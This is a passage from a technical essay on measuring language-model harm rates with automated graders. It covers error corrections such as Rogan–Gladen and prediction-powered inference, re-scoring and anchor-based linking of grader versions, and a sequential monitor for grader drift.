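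Lasting disagreement between groups of raters isn't a labelling error, and collecting more labels won't remove it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the same toxic content repels some readers and engages others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text. Suppose one group of raters calls 10% of responses harmful, another calls 20% harmful, and neither group's judgments change. A panel drawn equally from both would report 15%. A later panel with four fifths of its raters from the stricter group would report 18% for the same responses. To avoid this shift, a team can keep the mix of raters constant or report each group's rate separately. Ford and colleagues found no clear differences by raters' age or gender, but with at most 29 raters, all native speakers of US English, they could easily have missed moderate ones.

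Statistical models can remove some differences between raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch models, which come from educational testing, to jointly estimate how hateful each text is and how severe each rater is. If raters have labelled overlapping sets of texts, the model can place their ratings on one scale. The basic model, however, assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every text, so it can't resolve disagreements in which two groups find different texts harmful. Language models are also a poor substitute for a varied panel. When the paper placed them on a scale based on human ratings, all fell on the same side of the median person.

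### Keeping the old definition or adopting a better one

If a developer keeps an old definition of harm, its existing labels remain usable and it can't make its models look safer by changing the definition. But an old definition may leave out harms that only newer models can cause, or that people have since learned to recognise, so a consistent series of labels can miss what now matters most. Pinterest judges its raters and graders only against the newest labels, which makes sense for a company that has to enforce its current policy but doesn't produce a trend.

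The choice of definition can determine whether measured harm rises or falls. Suppose 10% of an older model's responses are harmful under the old definition and 14% under the new one. For the newer model, the figures are 6% and 15%. Harm fell by 4 points under the old definition and rose by 1 point under the new one, and both statements are correct. A developer that changed the definition and the model at the same time would report a 5-point rise, from 10% to 15%, which is wrong under either definition.

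Reporting both series avoids this, and it requires relabelling only a sample from each generation. The Arena researchers also recommend publishing one measure that uses a fixed standard and one that uses the current standard. Voters may have become harsher partly because they now need more from a model, and a measure of satisfaction should reflect that. If the older model's outputs no longer exist, the new series has to start with the current model. The developer can still label the next generation or two under both definitions, so readers can see how far the results differ.

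If a developer can pay for only one series, the choice depends on the claim it wants to make. Claiming that a model is safer than its predecessor requires the same definition for both, and the developer can use the better definition if someone kept the older outputs. It needs only the current definition, and no old labels, to claim that today's model is safe enough to release.

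## Correcting a measured rate for the evaluator's errors

With human labels, a team can estimate a grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then use them to estimate the true harm rate from the measured one. If the labeled outputs came from an earlier model, this correction can exaggerate a false trend. Even with new labels, the corrected rate is often too imprecise to show anything but a large change.

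### Solving for the true rate

Solving the earlier formula for the measured rate, q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), for the true rate p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders. Subtracting the FPR removes the flags that the grader would raise even if no output were harmful. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J, scales the remainder back up.

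In the earlier example of a frozen grader, both models had a true harm rate of 10% and the FPR was 2%, but the TPR fell from 90% on the older model to 60% on the newer one. The correction recovers the newer model's true rate from its measured rate of 7.8%:

(0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10

If the team uses the older model's TPR instead, it gets 0.058 / 0.88, or about 6.6%. The older model's corrected rate is 10%, so the team would report a fall of 3.4 points when the true rate had not changed. The uncorrected rates, 10.8% and 7.8%, differ by only 3.0 points, so correcting with the outdated TPR is worse here than not correcting.

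Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake. For harm rates, his formula becomes

error = [p × (TPR₂ − TPR₁) + (1 − p) × (FPR₂ − FPR₁)] / (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

where 1 stands for the model that supplied the labels and 2 for the model under evaluation. In the example, the error is 0.10 × (−0.30) / 0.88, or −3.4 points. When harm is rare, the FPR matters much more than the TPR. At a true rate of 10%, a rise in the FPR from 2% to 4% would add about 2 points to the corrected rate. The denominator also means that a poor grader magnifies any mismatch. If TPR − FPR were 0.3 instead of 0.88, the same 30-point drop in TPR would cause an error of 10 points.

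Even with the right error rates, the correction only estimates the rate the human labellers would have reported. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish errors in applying a definition from faults in the definition. As an extreme case, they imagine a study that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. A grader could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

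### How large a change the labels can detect

The corrected rate is uncertain because the team has only a sample of graded outputs and because it has estimated both error rates from limited labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes all three sources:

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of graded outputs, m₁ the number of labelled harmful examples and m₀ the number of labelled harmless ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

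Suppose the team has graded 1,000 of the newer model's outputs and has labels for 100 harmful and 400 harmless examples. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. For the older model, on which the grader is more accurate, the same sample sizes give a standard error of 1.4 points. The difference between the two corrected rates has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.4²), or about 2.4 points.

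An estimated change of less than about 4.8 points could therefore easily be due to chance. The true rate would have to fall by about 6 points, from 10% to 4%, for the comparison to detect the improvement four times out of five, and many trend claims are about smaller changes.

Grading more outputs is easy, but it reduces the uncertainty only up to a point. With 10,000 graded outputs, the standard error of the newer model's rate falls from 2.0 to about 1.5 points. With an unlimited number it would still be 1.4, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Running both models on the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, since prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

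The team can also choose how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless examples, and Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this. For the newer model, the rule gives about 2.6 harmless examples for every harmful one. Switching to that from the 4 to 1 split assumed here would barely change the standard error. Harmless examples matter more when harm is rarer. At a true rate of 2%, uncertainty about the FPR accounts for about 60% of the variance. The corrected rate can be negative. If the grader flags 1% of outputs and the estimated FPR is 2%, the formula gives −1.7%, which the team can only report as a rate near zero with a wide interval.

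Fiedler cites work in veterinary epidemiology showing that correction can make a single estimate less accurate on average. This happens with the older model, whose raw rate is only 0.8 points too high. Including sampling error, the raw rate is typically off by about 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 after correction. The correction is still worth making for the trend, because it removes the false 3-point fall.

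A team may get a more precise estimate without the grader. If people label 500 randomly drawn outputs from the newer model and the team uses only those labels, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or 1.3 points. The correction also used 500 labels, but its standard error was 2.0 points. Finding 100 harmful examples by random labelling would take about 1,000 labels, and those labels alone would give a standard error of 0.95 points.

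Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has a smaller variance than human labels alone, assuming the same number of random labels and unlimited graded outputs. A grader equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs needs to be about 93% accurate at a true rate of 10%, and about 98% accurate at a true rate of 2%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

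The correction is most useful when a team can reuse one set of labels many times, for example to measure the same model every week on new prompts. The grader's errors on the labelled outputs then have to remain representative of its errors on the new prompts. *Who Drifted* points out that such methods treat the grader's errors as fixed. If the provider updates the grader, the team has to re-estimate both error rates by running the new version on the labelled outputs, but it can keep the human labels.

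### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March 2026 audit, does this for jailbreak success rates.

In the example, the grader flags 108 of the older model's 1,000 outputs, and 90 of these are harmful, so its precision is 90/108, or 83%. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives 10.8% × 83% = 9%, but the true rate is 10%. The multiplication removes the 18 false positives but doesn't add the 10 harmful outputs that the grader missed. In general, it gives TPR × p, the rate of harmful outputs that the grader caught, which can't be higher than the true rate, p.

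This makes precision scaling risky for measuring trends. For the newer model, 60 of 78 flags are correct, so precision is 77% and the scaled rate is 6%. Harm appears to fall by a third, from 9% to 6%, while the raw rate falls by 28%. Dividing each scaled rate by that model's TPR would give 10% for both models, but the TPR can't be estimated from the audit because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

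Precision also changes with the harm rate, even if the grader's error rates stay the same, so a team can't reuse an old precision figure for a safer model. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, precision is 83% when 10% of outputs are harmful but only 48% when 2% are.

Scaling can still expose an inflated result. The audit includes the best-of-N attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any response. More attempts give the grader more chances to wrongly flag one. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before scaling and the lowest after it.

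The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful, as the audit's full set suggests, one flagged response gives a 22% chance that the attack worked. Five would raise that to 71% if the grader's mistakes were independent, but the real gain is probably smaller because a grader that misjudges one response to a request is likely to misjudge similar ones.

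### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the model under evaluation, they also show directly how often that model is harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses this information as well:

1. The grader scores a large number of outputs, and the team calculates the average score.
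2. People label a random sample of outputs from the same model on the same kind of prompts, and the grader scores this sample too.
3. For each labelled output, the team subtracts the human label from the grader's score. The average of these differences is the grader's average error.
4. The team subtracts the average error from the average score in step 1.

As a formula,

p = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

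where f is the grader's score, y is the human label, the first sum runs over the N unlabelled outputs and the second over the n labelled ones.

Suppose the grader flags 780 of 10,000 outputs from the newer model, or 7.8%. People label another 500 and find 50 harmful. The grader flags 30 of those 50 and 9 of the 450 harmless ones, 39 in total. Its average error is (39 − 50)/500, or −2.2 percentage points. Subtracting that error from 7.8% gives a corrected rate of 10%. The team doesn't need to calculate the TPR or FPR, and the method works equally well for continuous scores.

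The variance of the corrected rate is the variance of the individual errors divided by n, plus the variance of the grader's scores divided by N. In the example, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the 500 labels alone.

The basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues doesn't require an accurate grader, but it makes two assumptions about sampling. The first is that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent random draws from the same distribution, which rules out labels from last year's model or labels for flagged outputs only. The second is that the grader is independent of the data. A team that has adjusted its grading prompt or threshold on the labelled outputs needs new labels for the correction, because the grader will look more accurate on the old ones than it is.

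An inaccurate grader doesn't bias the result, but it can make the interval wider than the human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

p = (average human label) + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled outputs − grader's rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The program estimates the best λ from the data. In the example, λ is about 0.7, and the standard error falls from 1.1 to 1.04 points.

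Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen to prediction-powered inference when the labeled set has a different harm rate from the model being measured. If the grader's TPR is 90% and its FPR is 2%, it overstates the harm rate by 0.8 percentage points on a model that is harmful 10% of the time. On a model that is harmful 2% of the time, the measured rate is 3.8%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the 0.8 points and gives 3.0%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%. This advantage holds only if the TPR and FPR stay the same. If they change between models, both methods need labels from the new model, and prediction-powered inference then makes better use of them.

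Neither method requires the grader to be equally accurate on every kind of harm, as long as the labelled outputs have the right mix. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes an alternative that includes the TPR and FPR in the estimation itself and can allow for differences between groups of outputs. This could help if, for example, the grader recognises threats much better than propaganda.

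### A test with known answers

Fiedler compared these methods on multiple-choice questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the final answers and judged whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled set. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

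| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grader results | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

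In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but correcting with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It also accepted about 65% of Gemma 3's incorrect reasoning, so TPR − FPR for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. Because this difference was so small, Rogan–Gladen with each model's own error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval didn't contain the true value.

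A team that wants to use fewer labels by sharing the evaluator's error rates between models needs evidence that those rates are close. The lack of a statistically significant difference in a small sample isn't enough. In the mathematics result, the difference in TPR − FPR between the two models wasn't significant, yet sharing the error rates turned a near tie into an apparently clear lead for Qwen.

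PPI++ also did well in law and engineering, where all its intervals contained the true difference. These tests show that borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison between real models. But they are small and compare two similar models on correctness rather than harm, so they don't show how large the errors would be for a safety metric.

### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much any correction of this kind can save. They consider yes-or-no labels, randomly drawn outputs and methods that are right on average whatever the grader's errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels for one model. They prove that the grader can make each human label worth at most

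1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even if it scores an unlimited number of outputs. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit, so a cleverer formula can't beat it under the same conditions.

In the running example, ρ² is 0.72 for the older model and 0.42 for the newer one. On the older model's outputs, each human label is therefore worth up to 3.6 labels, compared with up to 1.7 on the newer model's.

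Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that a grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This holds when the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. They have in mind a new model that is better at the task than the grader is at judging it. In a safety test, success means a safe response, so the second condition is that the grader misjudges at least as many responses as are harmful.

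The newer model in the example doesn't meet this condition, because it is harmful 10% of the time and the grader is wrong on only 5.8% of the model's responses. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply, although the actual figure of 1.7 is still lower. A grader can become less useful simply because models get safer. If the model's true harm rate fell below about 3% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the condition would hold. At a true rate of 2%, the grader would be wrong on 2.8% of responses, and each label would be worth only about 1.3.

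A grader whose labels usually match human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels a team needs. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful and a grader flags 2% at random. Its labels match human labels 96% of the time and give the correct harm rate, but the two sets of labels are uncorrelated, so the team needs as many human labels as it would without the grader. The team also couldn't know that the grader's rate was correct without estimating the rate from human labels.

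Dorner and colleagues tested how much a model grader reduces the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The reduction was less than half in every case except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Larger reductions are possible where a developer has enough data to train a specialised grader, or where judging a response is much easier than producing one. That is true of recognising a plain refusal, but probably not of deciding whether a set of technical instructions would work.

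A team with a frozen grader may need more human labels for a newer model than for an older one. Without a grader, estimating a 10% harm rate with a standard error of 1 point would take 900 human labels. With unlimited graded outputs and the best weighting, it would take about 250 for the older model in the example and about 520 for the newer one.

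## Linking old and new evaluators with anchor items and re-scoring

Suppose a developer reports a harm rate of 12% for an older model, graded with last year's grader, and 8% for its successor, graded with this year's. The developer then re-scores the older model's stored outputs, and this year's grader marks 7% of them as harmful. Under the same grader, the harm rate rose from 7% to 8%, although the reported figures showed a fall.

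*Re-scoring* means running a current evaluator on the stored outputs of earlier models. It splits the reported change into a part that comes from the grader and a part that comes from the models:

8% − 12% = (7% − 12%) + (8% − 7%)

The grader accounts for −5 points and the models for +1. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the +1 has a sampling error of about 2.3 points either way. The developer therefore no longer has evidence of an improvement, but it hasn't shown that the newer model is worse.

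If the old grader still runs, the developer can also use it on the newer model's outputs. Suppose it marks 11% of them as harmful. Harm has then fallen by 1 point according to the old grader but risen by 1 point according to the new one, and only human labels can settle which is right. The time when a team runs both graders on the same outputs is called an *overlap period*, and it has to begin before the provider withdraws the old grader. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study and has no English scores for that version.

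Re-scoring is cheap. In *Who Drifted*, a call to the stronger of two graders cost about $0.0016 for a short item. At that price, a team could re-score 1,000 outputs from each of ten earlier models for about $16.

### What to keep

A team can only re-score what it has stored. For each model it needs:

- every prompt and system instruction, and every complete response, including empty ones and failed attempts at a jailbreak
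- the model's version, its decoding settings and the limit on response length
- the grader's version, prompt, settings and raw output, along with the parser and the threshold
- each human rater's label, with its date and the definition of harm in force at the time

Re-scoring requires keeping the responses the old grader passed as well as those it flagged, because a new grader may flag some that the old one passed. Jailbreak tests need particular care. If the old grader picked the most harmful-looking of 100 attempts and the team threw the other 99 away, the new grader can't score those 99, though it might have rated one of them more harmful.

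Sunkavalli stored all 110,571 requests and responses word for word because the service that hosted the graders didn't let users set a random seed, so nobody could have reproduced the scores exactly. The terms for the English essays forbid republishing them, so for these the public archive contains the scores, the official essay numbers, and a script that checks whether a user has the right copy of the essays. A developer that doesn't want to publish harmful outputs could do something similar and let an outside auditor re-score the originals.

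Re-scoring stored outputs can't fix every mismatch. If the older model answered 400 prompts and the newer one answered 600, the comparison has to use the prompts both models answered. If the older model's responses were cut off at 512 tokens, re-scoring can't show what the model would have written next.

### What happened to American reading scores in 1986

When only the scores of the old outputs remain, the team needs *linking*, estimating a rule that places scores from two evaluator versions on one scale. Schools and testing companies have long had the same problem with exams, since they can't give students the same questions every year.

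Test designers usually repeat some questions so they can compare scores across years. Suppose last year's students got 60% of the questions right, both on the repeated ones and on the rest. This year's students get 60% of the repeated questions right but only 50% of the new ones. This year's students are probably as good as last year's, and the new questions are probably harder. To link graders, evaluators use fixed responses instead of repeated questions. A set of these responses, usually with human labels, is called an *anchor set*.

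The method can fail even when the repeated questions are identical. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a national sample of American students aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1986 reading results showed large drops since 1984 among the 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials doubted the drops because scores looked normal for 13-year-olds and in other subjects, and because publishers of other tests and state officials had seen nothing similar. The possible causes they considered were statistical errors, the types of question, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a testing day.

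*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It couldn't rule out the changes that NAEP had made to the assessment itself, and it concluded that nobody could estimate their effect from the existing data. So in 1988 NAEP ran a bridge study, in which it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to a sample of students. A bridge study is the equivalent of an overlap period for graders.

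*'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that, after the bridge study, the analysts concluded that most of the drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Reading had declined only slightly and had recovered by 1988. NAEP still left the 1986 results out of its trend report because its analysts didn't fully understand them. The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after two consecutive assessments had included them.

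For graders, this means a grader has to receive anchor items in the same way as real outputs. If it scores anchors one at a time but real outputs in groups of ten, or after longer instructions, its anchor scores may not show how it scores the real outputs.

The officials looked for a fault because the result was implausible. Education Week (1988) quoted one participant in the debate who argued that the assessment isn't doing people much good if they look for other explanations whenever it shows something surprising. A developer will probably also investigate a sudden rise in harm more eagerly than a welcome fall. Planning a bridge study before the results come in avoids this bias.

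### Linear linking

The simplest way to link two numerical scales is to match their means and standard deviations on the anchors. If x is a score from the old grader, its equivalent on the new grader's scale is

y = μnew + (σnew / σold) × (x − μold)

where μ is a grader's mean score on the anchors and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the old grader's anchor scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the new grader's have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An old score of 8 is two standard deviations above the old mean, so it becomes 7, which is two standard deviations above the new mean.

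A team can convert an old average with this formula even if it has lost the individual scores. To convert the share of responses above a cut-off, it needs the individual scores and must also convert the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off for harmful responses is 7 on the new scale, it is 8 on the old scale.

An ordinary regression line would pull extreme scores towards the mean. If the two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.7, regression would convert the old 8 to 6.4 instead of 7. For a single response, 6.4 is the better guess, but too few of the converted scores would pass the cut-off, so the older model would look safer than it should.

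Graders that answer only yes or no need another rule. Let *a* be the share of anchors flagged by the old grader that the new grader also flags, and let *b* be the share of unflagged anchors that the new grader flags. An old measured rate q then converts to

a × q + b × (1 − q)

In the opening example, suppose the older model's outputs no longer exist but the team has 200 anchors, 100 of which the old grader flagged. If the new grader flags 50 of those and 1 of the other 100, the old rate of 12% becomes 0.50 × 12% + 0.01 × 88%, or about 6.9%, which is close to the 7% that re-scoring gave. But the small number of anchors adds a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as the change the team wants to measure. The rule also assumes that the two graders disagree about the anchors as often as they would have disagreed about the lost outputs.

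Sunkavalli tested several linking rules on the Portuguese essays, which graders marked from 0 to 1,000. The test linked each of twelve graders to human marks, not to an earlier version of the same grader. Without correction, the typical error was 191 points. Adding a constant to each grader's marks reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Linear linking with 100 anchors gave 154, which isn't clearly better. *Equipercentile linking*, which matches each mark to the mark with the same rank, gave 178. It can fit any curve in the relationship between two scales, but with so few anchors it also fits the random errors in their marks.

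All of these rules correct averages much better than individual marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays should have passed but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, and 1% should have failed but passed. After a constant correction with 100 anchors, the figures were 10% and 16%. A quarter of the essays still got the wrong result, but the errors partly cancelled, so the overall pass rate was off by 6 points instead of 55. The same cancellation makes a harm rate more accurate, as long as the errors balance in the same way for every model generation.

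The correction worked well for a change of grader version. Anchoring Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each on 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline between them almost exactly, on average. The error remaining after a single correction had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so it would usually be no more than 13 points in either direction.

However, the link may not hold for other material. Relative to human marks, some graders' strictness differed by as much as 0.8 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. Replacing five separate criteria with one overall mark affected some graders nearly as much, even on the same essays. A team that links two graders on general chatbot answers can't assume that the link holds for jailbreak responses or after a change of rubric.

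### An audit of about 200 calls

Before applying any link, a team needs to know whether one can work, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes an audit for this. Both versions of a grader score each of the 48 anchor proposals described earlier, a mix of clean and flawed ones, at least twice, which takes about 200 calls. The audit then tests for the three changes that grader replacements can cause, also described earlier, starting with a loss of resolution, then a change in order, and then a shift in origin.

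| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new grader still tell items apart? | More than half of the items get the same score, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new grader |
| Do the items keep their order? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Re-score the old items or keep the old grader |
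| Has only the level moved? | The versions put more than 10% of items on different sides of the cut-off | Correct the scores using the anchors |

The sequence prevents a team from correcting the mean score of a grader that has stopped working. Mistral-Small 3.2, the version that gave nearly all proposals the same score, failed both parts of the resolution test. The gap between clean and flawed anchors was a less reliable sign of failure than the repeated score, because it fell below the limit only about half the time when Zhang and Yang redrew the anchors at random.

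They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so they then tried the audit on two new pairs of hosted graders, with 288 calls for each pair. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the new version could still tell clean anchors from flawed ones, but the two versions put 12.5% of anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, so the audit recommended correcting the scores. The versions disagreed in the same way on 33% of 220 other proposals, and a correction fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%. The audit also recommended a correction for the two DeepSeek models, but nobody checked whether it would have worked.

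In these two trials, Zhang and Yang applied their limits for resolution and for disagreement at the cut-off, but not the order test, which, taken literally, would have stopped the GPT correction. They measure agreement in order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. On the anchors, tau was 0.85 between the two GPT versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when each version scored the anchors again. Tau was also lower between versions than within them for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Following the table would therefore mean re-scoring or keeping the old grader in all four replacements for which the paper reports both figures. The small difference for GPT might be due to chance, since there were only 48 anchors, but tau between the versions was just 0.66 on the 220 other proposals.

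This makes re-scoring the better default whenever the old outputs exist. The evidence comes from research proposals, and graders may agree more on how to rank safety responses, many of which are plain refusals. But re-scoring takes few enough resources that a team doesn't need to rely on that agreement.

### Why no formula restores a changed order

A formula that converts old scores to new ones is normally increasing, meaning that a higher old score gives a higher converted score, so it can't change the order of the items. If the old grader scored response A above response B and the new grader does the opposite, any increasing formula will still put A above B. A decreasing formula would reverse that pair, but it would also reverse every pair on which the graders agree.

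Such swaps occur when a new version gives some criteria more weight than others. In this example, the old grader adds a response's danger and its specificity, and the new grader counts specificity three times:

| Response | Danger | Specificity | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |

A and B swap ranks, while C stays first. A and D both had an old score of 5, but their new scores are 7 and 13. No formula that uses only the old score can produce both new scores, so someone has to re-score the responses.

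Zhang and Yang prove this in general for graders that score items by a weighted sum of criteria. If the new weights aren't a multiple of the old ones and the items are varied enough, the two versions order some pairs of items the same way and others the opposite way. Any increasing or decreasing formula for converting scores between versions therefore puts at least one pair in the wrong order.

In their measurements, a linear formula fitted on all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved, for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, a formula fitted on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift. For Gemma, one fitted on 80 typically removed only a quarter. A team that cares only about averages could therefore link the two Qwen versions, but linking the two Gemma versions would leave most of the average shift.

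### Anchors that don't resemble the real outputs

Anchors chosen to be clearly good or clearly bad can test whether a grader tells the two apart, but they can misstate how far its scores have moved. For Gemma 4, the measured shift towards strictness was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the 220 other proposals.

The likely reason is that Gemma 4 was stricter on the weakest third of the proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on the middle third (by 0.20) and the strongest third (by 0.43). If equal numbers of anchors come from each third, the average shift is about 0.06 standard deviations towards strictness. If half come from the weakest third and a quarter from each of the others, it is about 0.24. The choice of anchors can therefore make the same replacement's effect look four times as large.

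Constructed anchors can also understate a shift. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was about 60% larger on the other proposals than on the anchors. A safety team could easily have the same problem if its anchors were all blatant harm or plain refusals, because both evaluator versions would grade those correctly and the team would miss a large change on borderline responses.

A linking formula can be badly wrong when the anchors' scores are too close together. Gemma 3 gave every anchor a score between 6 and 8. From these scores, Zhang and Yang estimated that the new score was 2.5 times the old score minus 11.67, which would convert an old score of 4 to −1.7. On other proposals, the formula increased the average gap between the versions more than tenfold.

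A team that wants to know the size of a shift should therefore draw its anchors at random from real outputs. Harmful outputs are rare, so the team may need to oversample them and weight the results by their true proportions. About 24 anchors spread across the quality range were enough to reproduce the audit's result for the Qwen and Gemma graders. When only 8 anchors were drawn without regard to quality, 62% of the draws didn't contain the clean and flawed examples that the resolution test needs.

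### Monitoring a grader continuously

An audit works when the team knows it is about to replace a grader, but a provider can change a hosted grader without notice. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 anchor essays detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays. Each test has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is acceptable for a single test, but a team that ran 52 independent tests in a year would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

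In *Who Drifted* (June 2026), Yitao Li describes a monitor for a deployed system whose answers a strong grader regularly scores. The monitor lets a team check after every item. When the scores fall, the monitor has to determine whether the system got worse or the grader changed.

The method uses 200 anchor items with human ratings. After every fifth answer from the system, the program draws one anchor at random, has the current grader score it, and subtracts the human rating. It then compares this gap with the average gap at the start. A grader that has always scored 0.1 higher than people causes no alarm, because only a change in the gap triggers one. The anchors and their ratings are fixed, so the gap can't change just because the system's answers get worse.

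A single unusual score is weak evidence, so the monitor accumulates evidence by betting. It starts with 1 unit of play money and stakes part of it on a prediction about the next anchor score, such as that it will be lower than the baseline. If the grader has become stricter, these bets tend to win, and fifty wins of 10% each would turn 1 unit into 117. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however often someone checks. In one experiment, the grader scored five qualities, and the monitor placed one bet on higher scores and one on lower scores for each. With these ten bets and an alarm at 100 units, the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%.

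The monitor places a separate set of bets on the system's own scores. If a grader becomes stricter, these scores fall too and can set off a system alarm before the anchor alarm goes off. After a system alarm, the monitor therefore waits for a *guard window*, a set number of further answers, such as 300. If the anchor alarm has gone off by then, the monitor reports that the grader changed; otherwise, it reports that the system changed.

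Li ran the monitor on streams of 1,200 rated chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300. In one test, the grader switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored answers up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 more answers. On a second dataset of Reddit post summaries, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

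The monitor never attributed this switch to the system, but that proves little because the new grader was more lenient and the system alarm responds only to falling scores. In a harder test, the same grader received a stricter prompt, which lowered most of its scores by 0.04 to 0.15. The table shows the verdicts on the chatbot answers with a guard window of 300.

| What really changed | No alarm | Verdict: system | Verdict: grader |
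|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System got worse | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Grader got stricter | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Both | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The paper counts the verdict "grader" as correct in both of the last two rows, which gives 110 correct attributions in 120 runs. With a guard window of 50, 91 were correct. On the Reddit summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, all 120 were correct with the longer window.

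However, the system had also got worse in 53 of the 110 correct runs, and the verdict doesn't show that. Li chose this rule because a changed grader makes the system's scores untrustworthy. A team that gets the verdict "grader" therefore has to re-score recent outputs before concluding that its system is fine. The monitor also missed 17 of the 60 cases where only the system got worse.

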